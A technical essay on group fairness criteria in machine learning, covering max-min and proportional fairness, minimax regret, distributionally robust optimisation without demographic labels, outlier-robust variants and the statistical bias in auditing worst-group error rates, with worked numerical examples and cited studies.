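Max-min fairness gives 90% of the appointments to the group that the clinic knows least about, and the number of people helped falls from 90 to 18. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that this loss can be arbitrarily large relative to the best allocation. They suggest proportional fairness instead, which maximises the product of the groups' benefits, and prove that its loss is bounded.

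Group 2 gains from max-min fairness, so it isn't levelling down, but 81 fewer people in group 1 get the appointment they need so that 9 more in group 2 can. This weakens the case for always putting the worst-served group first. Spending money on better records for group 2 could do more good than either allocation rule.

### Correcting unrepresentative training data

A parity constraint can also improve accuracy. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, study training data whose group proportions differ from those of the target population, where the developer will use the model. They assume that any given model has the same error rate within each group in the training data as in the target population.

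With two groups, the condition for an improvement is simple. Let ordinary training give error rates of e₁ for the majority and a higher rate, e₀, for the minority, and let training with a parity constraint give both groups the rate c. If the majority's share of the target population is π, parity lowers the overall error there when

π < (e₀ − c) / (e₀ − e₁)

For instance, if e₁ is 10%, e₀ is 30% and c is 18%, the limit is 12/20, or 60%. If the target population is split equally between the groups, parity reduces the overall error from 20% to 18%. If the majority makes up 90% of it, parity raises the overall error from 12% to 18%. If c is 30% or more, the minority gains nothing, and parity can't reduce the overall error for any mix of groups.

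Maity and colleagues also give conditions under which training with a parity constraint finds the best model for the target population. Besides the earlier assumption, the developer must be able to randomise between models, and the best model for the target population must have equal error rates across groups. The group proportions in the training data can then be wrong by any amount, because a model with the same error rate in every group has the same average error rate under any mix of groups. Wrong proportions therefore don't change which equal-error model is best.

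Some constraints, such as equalised odds, require equal error rates only among people with the same true label. For these, it is enough to add the condition that "yes" and "no" cases make up the same shares of the training data as of the target population. The mix of groups within each label can still differ between the two.

The researchers tested equalised odds on COMPAS, with four groups defined by gender and by whether the person was white. They trained the models on data with the original mix of groups. To represent the target population, they drew a test set with equal numbers from each group and the original share of reoffenders. Over 100 random splits, accuracy on this test set averaged 65.2% with a tight fairness constraint and 63.4% with a loose one. On test data with the original mix, accuracy was slightly lower with the tight constraint, at 66.0% against 66.8%.

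These results support parity over ordinary training when the proportions are wrong, but the theory gives no reason to prefer parity to minimax fairness. No group has a higher error rate under the minimax model than under equal error rates, so the minimax model's average error is at least as low for any mix of groups. This argument applies to overall error rates, not to equalised odds, which constrains false positives and false negatives separately. Neither method corrects biased labels.

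### Rawls, Harsanyi and priority for the worse off

John Rawls's maximin argument was about how to arrange a society's basic institutions, not about error rates. He measured people's positions by their share of primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. A group's error rate under one model is a much narrower matter.

The group with the highest error rate may not be badly off. A credit model could be least accurate for rich applicants with unusual sources of income, and minimax training would then allow more mistakes about poor applicants to reduce mistakes about rich ones. Rawls's principle does not justify this. An error can also benefit the person it is about, as when a bank approves a risky loan that the borrower copes with, or the police fail to find someone they are searching for.

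John Harsanyi's impartial observer would average wellbeing rather than errors, weighting groups by their size and each mistake by the harm it does. Suppose a mistake about a member of group 5 does k times as much harm as a mistake about anyone else. With five groups of equal size, A causes the least total harm for k below 9, D for k between 9 and 10, and B for k above 10. So even someone who gives no priority to the worst off could prefer B if mistakes about group 5 were harmful enough.

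Prioritarianism lies between these two. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, it adds up everyone's wellbeing after applying a function that makes each extra unit count for less the better off a person already is. Parfit introduces the subject with Thomas Nagel's example of a parent choosing between moving to a city and moving to a suburb. The city would leave a healthy child at a wellbeing of 20 and a disabled child at 10, while the suburb would leave them at 25 and 9. Maximin favours the city and a simple sum favours the suburb. Prioritarians can disagree, because taking square roots or logarithms before adding still favours the suburb, while the function −1/w, where w is a child's wellbeing, narrowly favours the city.

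Power means are the summaries of error rates closest in form to prioritarianism, because both add up separately transformed amounts. The tail average depends on ranks, so it is closer to the view Buchak defends in *Relative Priority*. She holds that the good of people who are worse off than others counts for more because of their relative position, although inequality isn't bad in itself. Rank-based rules of this kind usually give every position some weight, and more weight the worse the position is. The tail average instead gives equal weight to equal-sized groups that lie fully inside the tail, and none to groups outside it.

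However, all these theories are about individuals, and usually about their whole lives, whereas an error rate describes a group. Group 5's error rate of 20% under model A means that 800 of its 1,000 members get a correct decision and 200 don't, so giving priority to the group is an imprecise way of giving priority to those 200.

Error rates can also mislead about inequality when the stakes differ. Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, prove that if the probabilities for two groups differ at all, some set of utilities makes the difference in average utility as large as one likes. The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it puts no limit on the stakes. If the relevant differences in utility are at most K and those in probability at most ε, the disadvantage can't exceed 3εK. With K = 230,000 and ε of one percentage point, the maximum disadvantage is 6,900.

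Fadina and Schmidt use an example of college admissions with realistic stakes to show how a parity test can miss a large disadvantage. A college admits 80% of applicants from each of two groups, but admitted students in one group are 20 percentage points less likely to finish their degree. If a degree is worth 170,000 and everything else counts as zero, the average applicant from that group is worse off by 0.8 × 0.2 × 170,000 = 27,200. Including the student debt of those who drop out raises the difference to 36,800. They conclude that equal benefit would require better completion rates, which depend on what the college does for students after admitting them.

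## What happens when some groups are harder to predict, or are drawn differently?

If two loan applicants have identical files and only one of them repays, any model that uses only the file must be wrong about one of them. If 30% of the applicants with each possible file in a group turn out differently from the majority, the group's error rate can't fall below 30%. Similarly, if clerks record one outcome in ten wrongly at random, even a model that is always right will have a measured error rate of 10%.

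In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide a group's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that no model can avoid with the variables an organisation has chosen to record, so only new information about each person can reduce it. Bias comes from a type of model that is too rigid to fit the group, and a more flexible model can reduce it. Variance comes from training on one limited sample rather than another, and more training data can reduce it.

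### A group that can't fall below 30%

Suppose the lowest attainable error rate is 30% for group 5 and 4% for each of four other groups of the same size. A developer has two candidates (figures in per cent, lowest in bold):

| Model | Groups 1 to 4, each | Group 5 | Average | Worst group | Tail average (τ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 5 | 31 | **10.2** | 31 | **18** |
| G | 25 | 30 | 26 | **30** | 27.5 |

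The worst-group criterion selects G. With 1,000 people in each group, G makes 10 fewer mistakes than F on group 5 and 800 more on the other groups combined. Errors in those other groups don't affect the criterion until one group's error rate passes 30%. A tie-breaker wouldn't change the choice, because G's worst-group error is strictly lower than F's.

The tail average selects F because group 5 makes up only half of the tail and another group makes up the rest. Group 5 alone would determine the score at τ = 0.2, or at τ = 0.4 if it made up 40% of the population. Even in the example, the tail includes only one of the other four groups.

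In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) created this problem deliberately by training a linear classifier on groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples, with 20% of the labels flipped in one of the larger groups. Group DRO, which trains on the group with the highest loss at each step, used only the noisy group. Its worst-group loss on correctly labelled test data was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for their own method, which favours the group whose update most reduces the average loss across all groups. The correct labels followed the same rule in every group, so the 550 clean examples that group DRO ignored could have helped it learn that rule.

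### Judging each group by its excess error

The main reply is to judge a model by each group's excess error, or regret, which is the group's error rate minus the lowest rate attainable for it:

rᵢ(h) = eᵢ(h) − minimum over h′ in H of eᵢ(h′)

Minimax regret picks the model whose highest excess error is lowest. F's highest excess is 1 point and G's is 21, so it picks F.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two sources of numbers. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal chance. The developer must predict both with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error. Predicting 0.3 gives an average loss of 0.04 on the first source and 0.29 on the second, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Under the worst-case criterion, the developer would choose 0.6,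 although most of the loss on the second source is due to chance. Compared with the better of the two predictions for each source, 0.3 adds at most 0.03 to the average loss, while 0.6 adds up to 0.21.

Minimax regret can also favour a model with a high worst-group error. If models A to D are the only candidates, the lowest attainable rates are 4, 5, 6, 14 and 18%. The next table shows the excess errors in percentage points:

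| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Highest excess | Highest excess with a specialist model added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **2** | 12 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | **10** |
| C | 15 | 14 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 11 |

A is best because none of the four models has an error rate much below 20% for group 5. The last column adds a specialist model with 8% error for group 5 and 50% for everyone else. Adding it makes B the best choice, because it shows that group 5's outcomes are more predictable than they seemed. It makes sense for group 5 to have a stronger complaint in this case, but the ranking now depends on a model that nobody would use for the whole population.

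If the highest excess error is r, every group's error is within r of the lowest attainable for that group. Agarwal and Zhang prove that, with enough data, training comes close to the smallest r possible with the model class. The gap is proportional to B/√n, where n is the number of training examples and B is the largest factor by which any target distribution increases an example's weight. For a group that supplies 2% of the data, B is 50. The guarantee is weak if the groups need such different models that even the smallest r is large.

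Agarwal and Zhang also describe a case where the worst-group criterion arguably chooses better. Suppose, for illustration, that one model has error rates of 0% on the first group and 100% on the second, another has 50% and 90%, and a third has 51% and 40%. Their highest excess errors are 60, 50 and 51 points. Minimax regret picks the second model over the third, which lowers the first group's error by one point but raises the second group's by 50. Like the worst-group criterion, minimax regret depends only on the highest figure across groups.

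A tail average of excess errors is less extreme than their maximum. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) uses this average for topics instead of groups of people. It subtracts a baseline loss for each topic before taking the tail average, because training on the CVaR of the raw loss made the model focus almost entirely on difficult topics, such as long news stories.

### Different room for improvement

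The same amount of excess error may not be equally serious in every group. *Maximin Relative Improvement* illustrates this by predicting incomes in North Dakota from age. Compared with guessing the average income, knowing a worker's age can reduce the error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret achieves 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, so its predictions for white workers are worse than guessing the average. If the possible improvements are 10 units and 1 unit, the shortfalls are 1.8 and 1.74 units, which are nearly equal under minimax regret.

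The paper instead maximises the lowest share of the possible improvement that any group receives, which gives both groups 57%. No group can do worse than under the simple guess if that guess is one of the candidate models. The two groups' possible improvements were within a factor of 1.25 of each other in only 27% of 400 combinations of state, grouping and a single predictive feature. The method's proven error bound is inversely proportional to the smallest of the groups' possible improvements, so the method is least reliable when one group has almost nothing to gain.

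Where the law allows separate models, using A for groups 1 to 3, D for group 4 and B for group 5 gives each group the lowest error available from the original four models, so every group's excess error is zero. The average error is 9.4%, lower than A's, and the worst-group error is 18%.

Overlapping groups make this harder, because one person can belong to two groups whose best models give different predictions. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, construct an algorithm that, for suitable loss functions, finds one predictor with a small excess loss in every group. The data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021) notes that the predictor will typically lie outside the original class H. In this setting, the predictor's inputs must determine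 group membership, so the approach may be unavailable where the law forbids such inputs. A tighter guarantee also requires much more data, since the lower bound on sample size in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) quadruples when the permitted excess loss is halved.

### Estimating the lowest attainable error

Nobody can observe a group's lowest attainable error directly. Chen and colleagues used three methods to estimate the noise in the Adult income data. For men, one method gave a range of 10% to 19%, another gave 0.1% to 4%, and the third gave only an upper limit of 29%. The first two ranges don't overlap, so at least one must be wrong.

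A developer can more easily estimate the lowest error within a given class of models. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, fit a separate model to each group and use its training loss as the reference point. This makes small groups look easier to predict than they are. In ordinary linear regression with constant noise, fitting p coefficients to n people gives an average training loss of (1 − p/n) times the noise variance. With 10 coefficients and 50 people, the reference point is 20% too low.

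Testing the separate models on new data tends to produce the opposite error, because a model trained on few people does worse than the best attainable model. In preliminary tests on Adult, Chen and colleagues found that separate classifiers for men and women had higher error rates than a shared one. With those rates as reference points, the shared model would have had negative excess error. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, suggest adding data from other groups to each group's training data at a lower weight, and adjusting that weight to get the best result for the group.

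Overestimating a group's unavoidable error can hide error caused by poor data collection. When Chen and colleagues predicted ratings from book reviews, the mean squared error was 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors. They projected that more data on the less represented gender might eliminate this gap, which could otherwise suggest that ratings of women's books are harder to predict.

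Excess error is a group's error minus the lowest error achievable with the available data. Even when that lowest error is estimated correctly, subtracting it can hide the need for better data. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, cite evidence that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups. A bank that looked only at excess error could accept a 30% error rate for such a group indefinitely, even if better records would reduce it.

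Słowik and Bottou therefore recommend checking whether each group's lowest attainable error is acceptable before training a shared model. If it isn't, the developer should improve the data or the type of model first, because no shared model of the same type can do better for that group. Excess error is a reasonable test of how well a developer has used the available data, but not of whether the resulting system is good enough to use.

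### Moral weight and the amount of data

Ordinary training ties a group's influence to its share of the data, but Fallah and colleagues separate the two. With two groups, the developer minimises λe₁ + (1 − λ)e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the groups' error rates and λ is the moral weight given to the first group's. If that group makes up 90% of the population, λ = 0.9 counts every person equally and λ = 0.5 counts the two groups equally. The number of records for each group affects how accurately the developer can find the model that minimises this weighted sum. A developer can therefore collect extra data on a group without giving its errors more weight.

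Their fairness–accuracy frontier contains every model that no other model beats. One model beats another if it does at least as well on both groups' errors and on the gap between them, and better on at least one of the three. Because the gap counts separately, a model that is worse for both groups can remain on the frontier if its gap is smaller. This levelling down happens when one group is so hard to predict that even the model that is best for it makes fewer errors for the other group.

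The statistical version of the frontier takes account of limited data. For linear regression, Fallah and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of records between the groups. If the features vary in the same known way in both groups, the rule is

n₁/n₂ = λσ₁ / ((1 − λ)σ₂)

where σ is the standard deviation of each group's noise. With equal moral weights and twice as much noise in the first group, 2,000 of 3,000 records should come from that group. The extra records don't reduce the noise, but they compensate for each record being less informative. If the developer must also estimate how the features vary, and the groups need very different models, a more even split is better.

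Limited data can also change which group bears the errors. Suppose the two groups' losses are weighted equally (λ = 0.5), and estimation error raises one group's loss by 2 points while lowering the other's by 1.9. The weighted objective rises by only 0.05 points, so a developer who checks only the objective will miss the shift. In simulations by Fallah and colleagues, models trained with λ near 0 or 1 behaved like ideal models with a less extreme λ.

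### Splitting, merging and weighting groups

An auditor can change a model's score by redrawing the groups, even if every individual decision stays the same. Under model A, merging groups 4 and 5 lowers the worst-group error from 20% to 17.5%, which is the merged group's error rate. With population weights, the tail average at τ = 0.4 remains 17.5%, because the same people are in the tail.

Other mergers do affect the tail average. Combining group 5 with group 1 creates a group with 12% error and 40% of the population. The tail then contains group 4 and half of the merged group, so the tail average falls to 13.5%. With population weights, a merger leaves the tail average unchanged only if the merged groups were all entirely inside the tail, all entirely outside it, or had the same error rate.

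Group boundaries matter more when every group has equal weight. Merging groups 4 and 5 would give each of the four remaining groups a weight of 25% and lower the tail average from 17.5% to 13.2%. A developer could also improve the score by dividing a well-served group. Splitting group 1 into two groups, each still with 4% error, would lower the tail average from 17.5% to 15.6%.

Population weights avoid this second problem, but a small group can have almost no effect on the average of a large tail. Suppose model A also serves a sixth group, which makes up 1% of the population, while the original five share the rest equally. At τ = 0.4, the sixth group can make up at most 0.01/0.4 = 2.5% of the tail. If its error rate rose from 20% to 60%, the tail average would rise only from 17.6% to 18.6%. With equal weights for all six groups, the tail average would rise from 19.2% to 35.8%. An organisation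 that wants to keep population weights and still protect such a group needs a smaller τ or a separate cap on the group's error rate.

Excess error also depends on how the groups are drawn. Among models A to D, D has the lowest error for groups 4 and 5 combined, at 16.5%. A's excess is 1 point for the merged group, compared with 1 and 2 points for the separate groups. Merging groups can never raise the highest excess, because the same reference model must then be used for all of them.

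Chen and colleagues found large differences in error rates that did not show up when they compared only broad groups. On Adult, their model missed 44.8% of high-income women and 38.8% of high-income men, a gap of 6 points. Among executives and managers, it missed 41.2% of these women and 15.7% of these men, a gap of 25.5 points. In predictions of deaths in intensive care, error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Rates for narrower groups are less reliable, but differences this large give an auditor a reason to look further. Słowik and Bottou advise developers to release a system experimentally first and examine its worst errors for signs of a group they have missed, then add any such group and repeat the whole procedure.

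## What can be guaranteed when group membership is not recorded?

All the criteria so far require a record of who belongs to which group, and many organisations have no such record. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, point out that lenders in the United States generally may not ask applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex, except to test compliance with fair-lending rules. A developer can guess people's groups from other data. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes such guesses as useful but notes that they can add errors.

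### A limit for every large group

Another option is to treat each person as a group of one. The individual tail average, T, is then the mean loss of the worst-served share τ of people. The earlier limit for sets of groups now applies to sets of people. If a group makes up at least τ of the population, its average loss can't exceed T, because the tail contains the highest losses in the population. This holds even for groups that nobody has thought of. For a smaller group with share s, the limit rises to Tτ/s, as before.

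### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study services that retrain their models on data from current users. If a model serves a group badly, some members leave, the next round of training has less data from them, and the model may serve the rest even worse. For each group, they assume that

users next round = current users × ν(average loss) + new users

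where ν is the share who stay, which falls as the loss rises.

In one example, a service must choose a single number for two groups. One group wants −1, the other wants 1, and the loss is the squared distance. With equal groups, ordinary training chooses the average, 0. Suppose a share e^(−loss) of each group stays each round. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the average moves towards the number that group wants, so it keeps more of its users and the other group keeps fewer. Near an even split, the imbalance grows by about 10% a round. If the service minimised the highest group loss instead, it would stay at 0 and the imbalance would shrink by 63% a round.

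Hashimoto and colleagues don't know the groups, so they can't minimise the highest group loss directly. Instead, they use chi-square DRO, which weights individuals rather than groups. If the smallest group has a share s, they set the radius to (1/s − 1)², which makes the resulting loss an upper bound on every group's average loss. This radius is larger than necessary. For a 20% group it is 16, although 4 would be enough, and a stray factor of two in their training formula doubles it to 32. The bound is still valid at these larger radii, but it is looser.

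Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that a group can't shrink below a chosen share of users if its loss stays low enough in every round. For example, suppose the share of a group's users who leave equals its error rate, no group keeps more than 90% of its users, and one group supplies 30% of new users. If this group starts above 20% of all users, it stays above 20% as long as its error rate is at most 15%. They acknowledge that the corresponding condition on the DRO score is hard to verify in practice.

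In a test on simulated data with two groups, one linear classifier could work well for both, but the best classifier for either group alone was right only half the time for the other. With ordinary training, the minority's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs, while with distributionally robust optimization (DRO) it stayed at about 80%. Even when the minority made up 1% of the data, its accuracy under DRO was 75%.

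The second experiment used text autocomplete models trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. The researchers varied the mix of dialects and recruited 1,000 online workers. Each worker copied ten tweets in one dialect with help from one of the models, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. When the researchers ran a simulation by putting these answers into their model of user behaviour, DRO raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%, with slight decreases for Standard American English.

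The ratings came from real people, but the changes over time were simulated. The researchers assigned the dialects, so the workers may not write that way themselves. Users may also leave for reasons other than a model's errors. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) finds that a fairness criterion can fail to keep groups represented if it equalises something other than what makes people leave.

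### When every mistake counts the same

The guarantee is much less useful with zero-one loss. Mistakes fill the tail first, so a classifier with an overall error rate of p has an individual tail average of

min(1, p/τ)

With p = 10% and τ = 0.2, this is 50%. The formula depends only on the overall error rate, so minimising the individual tail average is the same as minimising the average error, except that models tie once their tail averages reach 100%. In the four-model example, the individual tail averages at τ = 0.2 are 50% for A, 58% for D, 67% for B and 95% for C. A has the lowest tail average, although its worst group has a 20% error rate, the highest worst-group rate of the four models.

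Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved the equivalence for DRO with a family of distances that includes chi-square and KL. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, used the formula above to extend the result to CVaR.

Model A's limit of 50% is far above its actual group error rates, but nobody could lower it without knowing more about the groups. If a model makes mistakes on 500 of 5,000 people, some set of 1,000 people always includes all 500. The chi-square limit is even higher, at 70% with the smallest sufficient radius and 100% with the radius that Hashimoto and colleagues use. In the earlier retention example, their chi-square score would guarantee that the group's error rate is at most 15% only if the overall error rate were below about 0.14%.

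DRO can produce a different model from ordinary training when log-loss is used in place of zero-one loss. But Hu and colleagues show that, for binary classifiers, any solution DRO training reaches is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which puts more emphasis on cases the model gets badly wrong. This added emphasis doesn't necessarily lower the error rate in any particular group.

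One study compared KL-based DRO with ordinary training on eight datasets, measuring the worst error under shifts in class proportions. DRO did better on two datasets, worse on five and equally well on one. The study recommends reweighting whole categories chosen by the user instead of individuals. On the Adult dataset, this lowered the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the average error from 15.3% to 18.7%. The categories could be the times or places of data collection, which an organisation may know even if it doesn't record race or sex.

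The equivalence doesn't apply to losses that vary in size, such as errors in a predicted medicine dose. A model can then lower the tail average by making its largest errors smaller, even if its average error rises.

### Choosing a classifier at random

Zhai and colleagues avoid the equivalence by randomising. Suppose five classifiers are each wrong for 10% of people, but at most one of them is wrong about any given person. Each classifier on its own has an individual tail average of 100% at τ = 0.1. If the organisation picks one of the five at random for each decision, nobody has more than a 20% chance of a wrong answer, so the tail average falls to 20% while the average error stays at 10%.

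Their algorithm builds such a collection by running a version of the regulator–learner game that weights each person instead of each group. It then chooses the probability of using each classifier. In tests on COMPAS and three image datasets, the random mixture had a much lower tail average than ordinary training when τ was small. When τ was large, the algorithm put nearly all the probability on the first classifier, and the results were about the same.

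Lowering the tail average doesn't necessarily reduce the number of mistakes in a real group. A group's expected error under the mixture is the average of its error rates under the individual classifiers, so if all five classifiers have 20% error in group 5, the mixture does too. Randomising can spread the risk more evenly within the group, which matters if the goal is to give individuals equal chances of a correct decision.

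Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the model with the lowest tail average may not have the lowest worst-group loss, and that their method lowers accuracy for the majority. People could also exploit the randomness by applying repeatedly. If only one of the five classifiers would approve an applicant, five independent attempts give a 67% chance of approval.

### Using recorded characteristics

Another way to avoid the equivalence is to average the losses of people with the same recorded characteristics, Z, before taking the tail average. Z could include age, postcode or the length of a document. Two classifiers with the same overall error can then have different scores. For a classifier with a 10% error rate and τ = 0.2, the tail average is 10% if mistakes are equally common for every value of Z, but 50% if they all fall on a fifth of people who can be identified from Z.

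Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong developed a method called DRO for covariate shift, which trains models on this criterion. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) describes the method's practical limits. With n people in the training data, each step requires solving a problem with n² variables, or 100 million for 10,000 people. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where d is the number of characteristics, so with ten characteristics, halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. The method also doesn't scale to deep networks that can overfit their training data.

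This narrower guarantee covers any group that Z defines and that makes up at least τ of the population. It also covers an unrecorded group if its members have the same expected loss as other people with the same Z. But if Z contains only age and postcode, and a speech recogniser makes more mistakes for people with a certain accent, their average loss can exceed the limit.

Lahoti and colleagues use recorded characteristics in a simpler way, called adversarial reweighting. A second model, the adversary, takes each person's features and true label as input and assigns weights that raise the main model's total loss. The main model then trains on the weighted data. In their experiments, a linear adversary worked best. It can raise the weight of a whole region of the data, such as low-income applicants who repaid, but not of isolated people.

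Performance is measured by AUC, the probability that a random "yes" case gets a higher score than a random "no" case. The table shows the lowest AUC of any group defined by race, sex or both. For DRO, the table uses the better of two ways to set the method's parameter.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Chi-square DRO | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
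| LSAC (law school) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

Adversarial reweighting helped the worst-served group on two datasets. On COMPAS, that group did worse by 0.016. Lahoti and colleagues describe this as no notable difference, but the drop is slightly larger than the gain on Adult.

They attribute the difference to how easily people's groups can be predicted from the data. A linear model predicted race from the features and labels with 90% accuracy on Adult, 94% on LSAC and 61% on COMPAS. These figures are hard to interpret without the size of each group, since always guessing "white" is 90% accurate if 90% of people are white. Still, the method can't be expected to help a group whose membership can't be predicted from the data.

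*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) trains a classifier to divide people into groups and uses a separate model for each group. These groups needn't match real demographic groups, so any benefit to the demographic groups depends on how closely the two divisions agree.

### Outliers

High losses can come from wrong labels or corrupted records as well as from badly served people, and DRO gives more weight to all of these cases. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect on COMPAS. With the original 5,049 training cases, both CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated between passes through the data. The researchers then removed the 1,000 cases that ordinary training fitted worst, in five rounds of 200, and both methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training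 got only slightly worse, but both DRO methods got much worse.

Their remedy, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), ignores a small share ε of cases with the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. They prove that every group's true loss is at most the larger of

- three times the DORO score
- (3σ/s) × √(ε/(1 − ε))

where s is the smallest group's share and σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss. For s = 20%, ε = 1% and σ² = 0.1, the second figure is 0.48. With a loss between 0 and 1, the theorem therefore can't guarantee an average group loss below 0.48, however low the score.

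The experiments are more encouraging. The table gives the accuracy of the worst-served group, in per cent:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square | Chi-square with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

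On CelebA, even plain CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by more than 12 points, although average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.8%. But the researchers used group labels to choose the settings and which version of each model to keep. The choice of version mattered a great deal, because worst-group accuracy under CVaR had a standard deviation of 21 points during training on CelebA. They found no satisfactory way to choose without group labels, so an organisation with no group labels at all can't expect to match these results.

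The best settings also don't match the theory. The smallest group on CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, so the guarantee would require τ to be at most 0.008, but DORO worked best at τ = 0.25. In a test with τ = 0.2, the best value of ε, the share of cases DORO ignores, was 0.5%. Losses alone aren't enough to distinguish a small, badly served group from a batch of bad records, and if all the ignored cases came from the smallest group, DORO would be ignoring more than half of it.

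Later papers identify limits to this approach. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) notes that nobody has proved that DORO's algorithm converges, and shows that it can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data. *Contextures* (2025), which revisits the DORO work, adds that DRO may produce almost the same model as ordinary training unless the developer also uses strong regularisation (a penalty on complex models), stops training early or changes the loss. Researchers are still working on the combined problem, which *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) addresses for models that predict the time until an event such as death.

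### Testing a finished model

Li and colleagues set themselves an easier task than training: to estimate how badly a finished model performs on its worst subpopulation of a given size. They use the tail average over recorded characteristics, Z, and estimate it on data that played no part in training the model:

1. Split the data. On one part, fit a regression that predicts the model's loss from Z.
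2. On the other part, find the share τ of people with the highest predicted losses, and average those predictions.
3. Add the average difference between these people's actual and predicted losses.
4. Repeat with the parts in different roles, and average the results.

After the third step, the estimate is essentially the actual average loss of the people the regression flagged. This correction keeps the regression's errors from directly affecting the estimate. But if the regression flags the wrong people, the estimate tends to be too low, because no set of that size has a higher average loss than the worst one.

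In large samples, the method gives valid confidence intervals if the regression's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/3), among other conditions. Li and colleagues also prove limits on the error in finite samples. These limits are proportional to 1/τ, where τ is the subpopulation's size, so they double when the subpopulation is half as large.

An auditor who doesn't want to choose τ can instead set a maximum acceptable loss and find the smallest subpopulation size for which the model meets it. For example, suppose Z identified the five groups in the four-model example and the maximum acceptable error rate were 18%. Model B would pass for subpopulations of any size, D for those of at least 25% of the population, A for those of at least a third, and C for none.

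The first case study compared linear regression with three other models for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between patients. On data from 4,788 patients, the four models had similar losses even for the worst 5% of patients, which supports choosing the simplest. But the loss for that 5% was up to six times the average, which the overall figures would not have shown.

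The second case study used satellite images labelled with 62 types of land use. On images from before 2014, four neural networks had similar accuracy, between 59% and 61%. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but a network based on CLIP, a model pre-trained on 400 million captioned images, did best on the worst subpopulations. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based network was also the most accurate, at 56% compared with 51% for DenseNet IRM. In Africa, the region where all four did worst, the figures were 38% and 31%. The worst-subpopulation test therefore picked the network that later did best, without using the later images. But this is one choice among four networks, and Li and colleagues included the CLIP-based one because earlier studies had already found it robust.

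## How are these criteria measured in an audit, and how much data does that take?

An auditor estimates a group's error rate from the share of mistakes in a sample of its members. In the British police test, the false match rate for Black women was 9.9%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. If the searches were independent, that standard error implies about 130 searches, and reducing it to one point would take about 890. Sampling error mostly cancels out in the average error, but it biases the worst-group error and the max-gap upwards, and the tail average to a lesser extent.

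### Why the highest measured rate is too high

Suppose five groups all have a true error rate of 10%, and an auditor tests 100 people from each. A group's measured rate will typically be about 3 points too high or too low. By chance, the highest of the five measured rates averages 13.6% and the lowest averages 6.6%, so the auditor will on average find a max-gap of 7 points even though the true gap is zero. The mean of the two highest rates, which is the tail average at τ = 0.4, averages about 12.5%. With 100 groups instead of five, the highest measured rate averages 18.2%.

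The bias is largest when several groups are nearly tied for the highest rate. With 1,000 people per group, the four models from the earlier example would have these worst-group errors (in per cent):

| Model | True worst-group error | Average measured worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20.0 |
| B | 18 | 18.7 |
| C | 19 | 20.4 |
| D | 19 | 19.0 |

Under A, only group 5 is likely to have the highest measured rate, so there is almost no bias. Under C, any of the five groups could have the highest measured rate, which makes C look worse than A even though it is better on this criterion. Because minimax training tends to produce ties, a simple audit will tend to understate its benefit. Noise also affects close comparisons. If an auditor tested B and D on separate samples of this size, D would appear to have the lower worst-group error about 42% of the time.

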